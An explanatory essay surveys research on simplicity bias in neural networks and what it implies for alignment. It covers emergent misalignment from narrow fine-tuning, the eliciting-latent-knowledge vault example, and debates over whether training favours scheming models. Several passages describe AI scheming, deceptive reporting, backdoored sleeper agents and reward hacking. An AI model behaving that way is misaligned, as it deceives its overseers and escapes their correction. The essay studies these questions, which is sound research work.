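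This is some of the most direct evidence that a language model generalizes in a way that is simple by a stated measure. Stability is also related to parameter volume, since a solution that survives disturbance has many working weight settings around it. But both measures start from the pretrained weights, so they measure what is simple for a model with this particular history. The comparison also uses only the narrow solution that the penalty happened to produce, and another narrow solution might be simpler.

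### Old names for birds

Harmless traits can also spread. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned a model to answer questions about birds using outdated names from a nineteenth-century book. The model then acted as though it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it mentioned the electrical telegraph when asked about recent inventions. Models fine-tuned on modern bird names did not do this.

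In English, "use old names for birds" is about as short as "talk like someone from the nineteenth century", and it changes the model's behaviour much less. But the second rule may be simpler for the model. The old names occur in old books, alongside old opinions and old facts, and pretraining rewarded the model for recognising that these go together. It probably did much less to reward learning a feature for people who use outdated bird names but are modern in every other way.

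This explanation is plausible but goes further than the experiment, which showed what the model learned but not how efficiently it could have implemented each rule. Nobody seems to have repeated the efficiency and stability measurements for the bird names.

### How far the trait spreads

If there were a simpler solution that confined the harmful behaviour to financial advice, a different training run might find it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using many schedules for the size of the training steps. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one that fitted the training data better also behaved better on other subjects. On 320 questions designed to reveal harmful behaviour, the largest advantage they found was about 2 points out of 100. Gaps reached nearly 19 points on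 some sets of only 24 questions, but shrank as the researchers added more questions.

This supports Soligo and colleagues only weakly, because Zhang and colleagues changed nothing but the schedule, used one model and one dataset for this test, and acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution.

Some of their other results fit the idea of a single broad trait less well. They fine-tuned models on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answers to chemistry questions on an online forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the low-rated answers caused more. The high-rated answers were not examples of bad behaviour, so fine-tuning may cause part of the effect by weakening earlier safety training.

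The misalignment was also uneven. In one set of results, average harmlessness ranged from 73 out of 100 on some questions to 99 on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict much of this unevenness before fine-tuning. They ran the original model on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts and recorded its internal signals. The closer a test prompt's signals were to the average for the training prompts, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73.

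The format of the examples also mattered. The model became less misaligned when the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and more misaligned when they rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, the code format reduced misalignment by 52.5%. The original model's internal signals for medical advice are presumably closer to those for ordinary conversation than its signals for code are. This suggests that a "broad" effect extends only to situations the model represents as similar to its training examples.

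Li and colleagues also challenge an earlier result, which Soligo's group built on, that models trained on different bad datasets end up with nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. There may therefore be several broad traits that are easy for a model to learn, and which one it learns depends on the data.

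A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model takes on an "evil persona", a character it learned to imitate in pretraining. Li and colleagues reject this because models they had simply told to be evil showed, on average, no such link between distance and harmfulness. But the correlations for these four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and the lowest was almost the same as that model's correlation after fine-tuning, −0.65. A persona that appears more readily in some contexts than in others would also fit their main result.

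*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives some support to that view. It describes models trained to behave in a certain way only after a particular opening text, such as one that sets up a "Playful Mentor". The researchers first trained some of these models to respond after this text as they normally would. The behaviour they trained later then spread much more widely beyond that context. For reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), a measure of how much the behaviour stayed confined to its context fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

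### Whether developers can keep a trait narrow

If broad solutions win because they need smaller weights, changing the pressure on the weights might change how far a trait spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The two rates followed a simple pattern:

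Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. The slope β is the increase in the other subject, in standard deviations, for each increase of 1 in the trained subject. For most pairs, the different models and training settings fell close to a single line. Exceptions included one model with a slope of 0.16 where the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

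Weight decay and low-rank training, which restricts fine-tuning to a small family of weight changes, hardly affected the slope. In the model tested most closely, neither changed it by more than 0.13. These methods reduced unsafe answers outside the trained subject mainly by making the model learn less within it too. This is some evidence against the idea that the size of the weights determines how far a trait spreads. The test is imperfect because ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, whereas Soligo and colleagues measured the size of the change from the pretrained weights.

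Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. In models trained on unsafe medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when fine-tuning changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself answers that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with the higher slope and about 26% with the lower one. Training later layers gave lower slopes for all ten pairs of subjects in the unsafe-advice tests. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behaviour spread almost completely to other subjects.

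Mukherjee and colleagues do not know why the layers matter. One possibility is that early layers affect features that many subjects share, while later layers can change the answer more locally. Whatever the reason, which solution a model finds simple depends on which weights a developer allows to change, as well as on what the model learned in pretraining.

All these rates depend on how researchers measure misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies use the same small set of questions, and that the results change with the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for a bad answer. Some answers may also count as misaligned because the model has become less capable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in length between good and bad examples largely explained why a handful of good examples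 seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. With lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the comparisons within a study. Several groups have found that the effects of narrow training spread beyond the trained task, and the measurements by Soligo and colleagues give a reason for it. How far the effects spread is much less settled.

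### Good behaviour can spread too

The efficiency argument also applies to good behaviour. If a broad trait is more efficient than the same trait confined to one subject, then a model that learns to be honest or careful in one area may become more so in others. This would be very useful to developers, who can only train on a small part of what a model will encounter.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested this directly. They started with a 7-billion-weight model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training, and more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 examples each. Half were ordinary helpful answers, and the other half were good responses to one kind of harmful request, either for harassment or illegal acts. To make the test stricter,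 they removed harassment examples that also involved weapons and illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation.

A larger model had written the good responses by criticising and revising bad ones according to a set of principles. The researchers used four sets, based on judging actions by their consequences, following moral duties, cultivating virtues, or serving human authority. They trained eight models on narrow data. All eight became much safer on a benchmark covering many kinds of harm, and also on the kinds the researchers had removed from their training data. Even the worst of the eight gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. Models trained on all kinds of harmful request were safer still.

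The benchmark consists of harmful requests, so a model could score well just by refusing more often. The helpful examples in the training data should have discouraged blanket refusal, but the model may still have learned to refuse anything that looks dangerous. That habit would still be a broad trait learned from narrow examples, though a less impressive one than good values.

A second test suggests that the models learned more than refusal. Del Pinal and colleagues asked them whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of different ethical outlooks. Models trained on responses based on consequences became more inclined to judge actions by their results, even though their safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. Training on responses based on duty made models less inclined to do so. The evidence was weaker for the principles about serving human authority, and the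 test of virtue showed little because the original model already agreed with most of the virtue statements.

How far good behaviour spread also depended on the principles behind it. The model based on virtues was the safest after training on all kinds of harmful request, but the model based on consequences was the safest after training on harassment alone. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that an outlook spreads better if pretraining has given the model a clear and consistent picture of it. They did not test this explanation, and they used only one small model.

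The studies of good and bad training did not measure the same things. Del Pinal and colleagues showed that good behaviour can spread, but they did not compare the weight norm or stability of broad and narrow good behaviour, so they did not show that it spreads for the reason Soligo and colleagues gave. Mukherjee and colleagues mention earlier work in which fine-tuning on true answers made models more accurate on new questions, which is another sign that useful traits can spread.

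Good pretraining data does not fully protect a model from bad fine-tuning, however. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models with different pretraining data, one of which had seen extra text about well-behaved AI systems. Before fine-tuning, that model misbehaved much less than the others. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture protected consistently better than the others.

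## Does a preference for simplicity favour intended behaviour?

When a model trained to behave well in one subject also behaves well in others, its inductive bias is helping its developers. Some researchers expect this to be the normal case. One can write their hope as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Networks favour functions that are simple for them.
2. This preference explains why networks generalize well to new data.
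3. The intended behaviour is among the simplest functions that fit the training data.
4. Training therefore tends to produce the intended behaviour.

Few people have defended the argument in exactly this form, but many accept parts of it. Mingard and colleagues accept the first two premises, at least for accuracy on ordinary data. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt the second, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues doubt the third.

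The meaning of "simple" can also change between premises. Premise 1 is about what is simple for a network, while premise 3 sounds most plausible when "simple" means simple to a person. The conclusion follows only if both premises use the same measure of simplicity.

### Good news or bad news

The AI researcher Nora Belrose took the hopeful side in an online discussion. Another participant had objected that training a chatbot to be helpful only makes it play a nicer character, without giving it good goals. Belrose replied that adopting a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations, which makes this a question about generalization. Networks favour simple functions, Belrose added, and "if anything the simplicity prior seems like good news for alignment". (A prior is a learner's preference among functions before it has seen any data.)

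Evan Hubinger, who gave the talk on deceptive alignment, answered that practically all the hope networks' inductive biases offer comes from how they differ from a true simplicity prior. Hubinger cited the talk's arguments about real networks and a separate argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that gives shorter programs more weight.

Solomonoff induction puts no limit on how long a program may run. A very short program could therefore simulate a universe with simple physics in which intelligent beings eventually evolve. These beings might work out that someone is using their outputs as predictions, predict correctly for a while to gain influence, and then mislead whoever relies on them. Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, thinks such arguments deserve little weight, if any. An ordinary network does a fixed amount of calculation on each pass, which is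 too little to simulate a universe.

Belrose replied that "simple" meant something like low frequency, where a function's output changes slowly as its input changes, and not short programs. Belrose would be shocked if this had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

Belrose is right that arguments about programs with unlimited running time do not carry over to networks, but the broader objection goes too far. Although nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, the low-frequency pictures in Teney and colleagues' random networks also compressed well.

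Premise 1 is fairly well supported for common architectures and a stated measure of simplicity, and Hubinger accepts a version of it. But it does not by itself imply that networks will learn the intended behaviour. A rule that sorts by colour is smooth and easy to compress whether or not anyone intended it. Hubinger has similarly argued that even if people and networks shared 99% of their inductive biases, the shared part would be the preference for simplicity that any successful learner needs. He does not think this preference is enough for alignment.

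### What the usefulness of deep learning shows

Belrose and Quintin Pope give a fuller case for optimism in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly argue against a different inference, that a bad goal is likely because there are many possible bad goals. They also argue that deep learning must be strongly biased towards networks that generalize the way people want, because otherwise it would have no economic value.

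They support this with an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on a separate set. The resulting networks classified nearly all the training examples correctly but got less than 53% of new ones right, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new examples. The bad networks often had weights close to those of the good one, so ordinary training could have reached them but didn't.

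This is good evidence that training has a helpful bias, but does not show that the bias is towards simplicity. Teney and colleagues provide better evidence for premise 2. They built a network without a simplicity bias, and it fitted its training data but was practically useless on new data.

The evidence is weaker for intended generalization, though some of it is encouraging. For instance, chatbots that learned to follow instructions from English examples also follow them in other languages. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues in which performance in training predicted performance on tests that looked fairly different. But a network can lose a lot of accuracy after a distribution shift and still do better than its rivals. The pneumonia network, for example, did clearly worse at a third hospital system, though the two systems that supplied its training images might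 still have found it useful.

Neural networks are also useful partly because developers notice failures, add examples, retrain and discard the models that still do badly. Commercial products have been through this process many times, so their success shows what inductive bias and human correction achieve together. Alignment researchers worry most about behaviour that people cannot check and therefore cannot correct, which leaves only inductive bias.

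Belrose and Pope also question what "simple" means in arguments about bad goals. Their worry resembles Sterkenburg's point that any set of probabilities corresponds to a code. If likely hypotheses get short descriptions by definition, "simple" just means "likely", and nobody can use an intuition about simplicity to find out what is likely.

Carlsmith uses the term "trivial simplicity" for cases where one hypothesis is simpler than another only in the sense that it covers more possibilities. If there is a murder in a town of a thousand people, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because it covers more suspects. Occam's razor is a substantive claim because it starts with an independent measure of simplicity and adds that simpler hypotheses are more likely.

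The charge is fair, and it applies to the hopeful argument too. If "simple" means "likely to be learned", premise 1 is true by definition and premise 3 just restates the conclusion. Carlsmith considers two measures of simplicity that avoid this problem: the length of a program that does what the network does, and the number of weights the network uses to do it. Carlsmith prefers the second. A network has a limited number of weights, so a function that needs fewer leaves more for other things that improve performance.

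### Honest answers and believable answers

Premise 3 is hard to test in general, because it depends on which behaviour people intended and which other rules fit. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) work through one case in detail, an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes a video of the vault and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

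Suppose a plan would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. The predicted video looks fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the swap somewhere in its calculations, so it contains the information that the diamond is gone. People want the reporter to reveal this information, but they can train it only on cases easy enough for them to be sure of the answer.

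The reporter could learn either of two rules. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of where the diamond is and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every easy case. When a plan fools people completely, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

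The costs of describing the two rules are roughly

translator = number of concepts × bits to translate each concept

simulator = bits for a person's model of the world + bits for reasoning with it + bits for finding the video

The translator can leave out how the concepts relate to each other, because the predictor has already computed what is going on. This seems to favour honesty, but the translator's length depends on how different the predictor's concepts are from the person's, while the simulator's length depends almost entirely on the person. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits and a person has 10,000 concepts. The table shows the translator's length for all 10,000 concepts and for a single question that involves 20.

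| Bits to translate one concept | Translator, all concepts | Translator, one question | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 million | 4,000 | 10 million |
| 5,000 | 50 million | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 20 million | 10 million |

If the predictor records what is at each point in space, translating "the diamond is in the vault" is easy, since the reporter only has to find the diamond and check whether it is inside. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, the reporter needs several more steps to identify diamonds and people. Christiano and colleagues worry more that parts of the predictor's calculation may match no concept a person would recognise. They see no obvious upper limit on how complex the translation could become. Training a separate reporter for each question helps the translator, as the table shows, but does not guarantee that the translator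 is the simpler option.

For a language model, the two rules may be much closer in description length. A model that has learned to predict human writing already has a good model of what people would say, and a simulator can reuse it instead of describing a person from scratch. The same pretraining may have given the model concepts like a person's, which would make the translator short to describe as well. Description length would then give no clear reason to expect one rule over the other.

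Mistakes in the training data favour the simulator. If people label one case in a hundred wrongly, an honest rule needs extra bits to record those labels as exceptions. Averaged over all labels, this adds about 0.081 bits per label, or about 81,000 bits for a million labels. A simulator that makes the same mistakes as people doesn't need these extra bits.

Harder examples do not always separate the rules either. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool another. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one that the observer has missed. A reporter that copies the observer will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, will get every such case right. It will still fail when the AI system exploits a weakness that no person could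 think of.

Penalising computation looks more promising than penalising description length. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the situation, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The penalty might therefore favour the honest translator. However, looking things up in a predictor with 10 trillion variables can also be slow, and simulating a person may be quick if the training questions are easy. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, but they regard this case as much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

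They try several other penalties and find counterexamples to most of them. One penalty favours reporters that use only the early stages of the predictor's calculation, before it has computed what the camera will show. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will go ahead with the theft only if nobody can notice. Early in its calculation, the predictor has already established that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it may not yet have computed whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers as soon as either result is available will report that the diamond is safe.

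A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, covers proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. This trick is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state if simulating a person is.

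Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case and reject a method as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail. Their examples show that the intended rule can be more complex than an unintended one, but they ran no experiments to test how often this happens in practice.

### Whether bad goals are simpler

Some researchers think that simplicity actively favours bad behaviour. Their main example is scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* divides a capable model into three parts:

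complexity of the model = world model + search procedure + goal

The world model is what the model has learned about how things work, and the search procedure finds actions that serve the goal. Hubinger expects these two parts to be about equally complex in all capable models, so any large difference in complexity comes from the goal. An aligned model needs either a full copy of the intended goal or a pointer to the part of its world model that represents what its developers want. Nearly any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well for now, so training can select a very simple one.

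Hubinger does not think the success of deep learning counts against expecting deception. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, he wrote that networks' tendency to find simple patterns instead of memorising is the whole reason to expect deception, since deception is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

Robert Kirk objected in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that a schemer also needs a pointer to what its developers are rewarding, because it has to aim at that to do well in training, if only as a means to an end. An aligned model could use the same pointer as its goal. Kirk also doubted that turning a short-term goal into a long-term one is a small change, because the model has to be able to plan that far ahead.

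Carlsmith thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference is tiny. If a model has a trillion weights, uses no more than 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then each concept takes at most a million weights on average. Leaving out honesty would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity. A schemer would still need the concept, because it has to know what honesty is to appear honest.

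The relevant quantity is therefore the extra complexity of using a concept as a goal once the model has it. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. Strings of 50 bits are enough to give each one a distinct label. If each bit takes one weight and the intended goal is of about average simplicity, a schemer's goal saves at most 50 weights out of a trillion.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how the bias works. It is a negligible share of the model's capacity. But if each extra bit halved the probability that training finds a function, a 50-bit difference would make the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that training works like this, while Hubinger seems closer to thinking that it does. When a commenter asked whether two or four times as much pressure against deception would be enough, Hubinger replied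 that this was only one or two bits, and that such a small gap in either direction would be surprising.

On the second view, every other bit counts as well. A schemer has to work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later. If the machinery for this reasoning took 50 extra bits to describe, those bits would cancel the whole advantage of the simpler goal.

That reasoning also takes time, as Hubinger acknowledges. Later in the same report, Carlsmith estimates how much computation this takes in a network that performs just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along with training takes ten steps, the schemer uses about 0.1% of its computation on it. A simpler goal saved at most 0.0001% of its weights, a percentage a thousand times smaller. The schemer may also have to keep checking whether it is safe to stop pretending, while people set traps for it.

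Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal. But the two percentages measure different things, and the estimate is for a single pass through a network. A model that writes out thousands of words of reasoning before it answers has many more steps available, and one with a memory doesn't have to make the decision again each time. Carlsmith adds that larger influences, such as when the developers stop training, could easily outweigh both effects.

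Hubinger's comparison also has an odd implication: if training selected strongly for the simplest possible long-term goal, that goal could be unrelated to the training tasks. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins that ends up wanting to maximise hydrogen, because hydrogen is a simple concept. Most people who worry about scheming expect a goal closer to the training tasks, such as a lasting desire for gold. But if concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals, that should favour the intended goal too.

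Belrose and Pope reject the division into parts. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and "goal" is a label that people apply to the resulting behaviour. If they are right, a model has no separate goal whose length one could compare.

They also parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits can do something very simple outside its training set, such as always giving the same answer, while a network that generalizes has to do something complicated. By the same reasoning, overfitting is simpler, so training should produce it. Since training usually doesn't, they conclude that the reasoning is bad.

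Carlsmith replied that it does not seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function everywhere else. Their own example of four-digit addition supports his reply. The network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A rule that adds correctly on those 992 and answers 0 otherwise has to include a list of them, which takes about 18,000 bits if they were chosen at random. A rule that always adds needs no such list, and neither does a schemer, which pursues the same goal everywhere and uses its knowledge of the world to tell when it is in training. The parody therefore fails, although the original argument is still weak for Carlsmith's reasons.

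Belrose and Pope give more direct reasons to doubt that training favours schemers. A bias towards low frequencies should count against a model that changes its behaviour completely in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. These are reasonable starting points, but useful models also have to respond to subtle signs. For example, a single "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction, and language models handle that well.

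Hubinger replied by citing *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Later safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger took this to disprove the idea that training naturally gets rid of deceptive reasoning. Another commenter objected that the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves. The experiment provides evidence about whether such behaviour lasts, but very little about whether training would produce it in the first place.

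### Complicated values and cheap pointers

The belief that intended behaviour is complex predates language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argued that no short description captures what people care about, and that leaving out even one part could be disastrous. For example, a future with everything people value except novelty might be one perfect experience repeated for ever. If a network had to learn all of these values from scratch, a cruder rule that fitted the same examples would almost certainly be shorter.

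Pretraining weakens this argument. Carlsmith compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", a Japanese idea of beauty in imperfect and impermanent things. Wabi-sabi may be much harder to learn, but someone who has learned both concepts can pursue either about as easily. Even if a model stored its concepts in order of complexity, with pleasure 15th and wabi-sabi 125,355th, the two positions would take about 4 and 17 bits to write down. Pointing to the more complicated concept would take only about 13 more bits.

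*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that models need to understand what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early, because pretraining uses so much human writing. The experiments on language models fit this view. Models pretrained on less text could detect certain grammatical rules but did not use them, and with enough pretraining they began to prefer those rules. The broad traits that emerge from narrow fine-tuning also seem to draw on concepts the models already had.

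However, understanding what people want is not the same as wanting it. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* complains that people constantly confuse the two, and adds that nobody disputed that an AI system could work out what people want. A schemer needs to understand its developers' wishes particularly well.

The more serious difficulty is that a pointer to something slightly different is just as simple. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger lists some things a model might end up pointing to: whatever a particular computer has stored, whatever a particular person says, or whatever Bob, the head of the company, says. All of these could fit the same training data. A language model has concepts for "true", "what an expert would say" and "what the person grading this will like", and in most training examples they lead to the same answer.

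Short pointers therefore counter the objection that intended behaviour is too complex to learn, and they reduce the advantage of simple bad goals. But they also make the intended rule and its closest rivals nearly equal in complexity, so a preference for simplicity does little to favour one over the others.

### Whether all learners find the same concepts

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect premise 3 to hold more often. Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. To predict where a football will land, it helps to know its speed and spin but not the position of each molecule. Wentworth proposes that the world determines which summaries are useful for prediction, that human concepts mostly correspond to these summaries, and that very different learners will arrive at the same ones. If so, translating between a network's concepts and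 a person's should be fairly simple, and the vault example would stay near the top row of its table.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues took seriously the possibility that AI systems might rely on concepts people don't use. They imagined a system that makes long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without ever representing what individual people believe or want. When they looked inside language models, they found some structures that people could recognise and many that people could not. They acknowledged that the models might still turn out to use mostly human concepts.

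The hypothesis is about which concepts a learner forms, but the experiments on image networks that seem to count against it mostly tested which concepts a network uses to choose a label. Networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way usually followed texture where people followed shape, and Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned to recognise animals from patterns that people could not see. A learner could have all the right concepts and still use the wrong one to choose a label. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues examined usually went by texture but still represented shape. Fur is also as real a regularity in the world as the outline of a cat.

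The invisible patterns are a harder case because people have no word for them, but some evidence still supports Wentworth. In Li and colleagues' comparison of learning methods, robust features carried over much better than non-robust ones. We would expect roughly this result if different learners share the features that people also see and each adds some of its own. If the account based on superposition is right, some of the invisible patterns may be mixtures of ordinary features.

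Large models trained on varied data also seem to resemble people more. Versions of CLIP predicted people's choices best in Demircan and colleagues' experiments. But CLIP learned from human captions, so its similarity to people may come from the captions rather than from the structure of the world. Only the latter explanation would support the hypothesis. The difference may not matter much for developers of language models, as long as their models keep learning mainly from human writing. It would matter more for systems that learn mostly from trial and error or from other AI systems' output.

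Vision gives good reason to think that networks represent many of the concepts people care about, and equally good reason not to assume that networks use these concepts as people would. Values may also differ from shapes, because the concept of a tree would be useful to almost any learner that lives among trees, while "fair" and "kind" are useful mainly for predicting people.

### From "among the simplest" to what training finds

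Even if premise 3 is true, the conclusion does not follow from it. A rule can be among the simplest that fit the data and still be much less likely than a slightly simpler one. If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, a shortcut ten bits shorter than the intended rule is 1,024 times as likely. The colour and shape rules for red squares and blue circles were both among the simplest, yet a person who wanted one could still get the other. The conclusion would follow only if the intended rule were simpler than every other rule that fits the data but behaves differently where it matters.

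Belrose and Pope think that many of these differences do not matter. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs. Where small black dots are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots catch the same food, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no fact about what the frog is "really" aiming at. They argue that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

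This is a good answer as long as those situations stay the same. A frog in a laboratory, surrounded by black pellets, will go hungry. The people who train a model do not know all the situations it will meet, and the model's own abilities may create new ones.

A preference for simplicity is much more useful when people can supply the missing examples that separate intended from unintended behaviour. The agent that learned to run to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin mostly learned to go to the coin when it was somewhere else in about 2% of the training levels. Many strange rules would also have fitted those levels, but "get the coin" was apparently the simplest rule left once "run to the end" had failed. People cannot make the same correction in the vault, because they would wrongly label the examples that separate the honest reporter from the human simulator.
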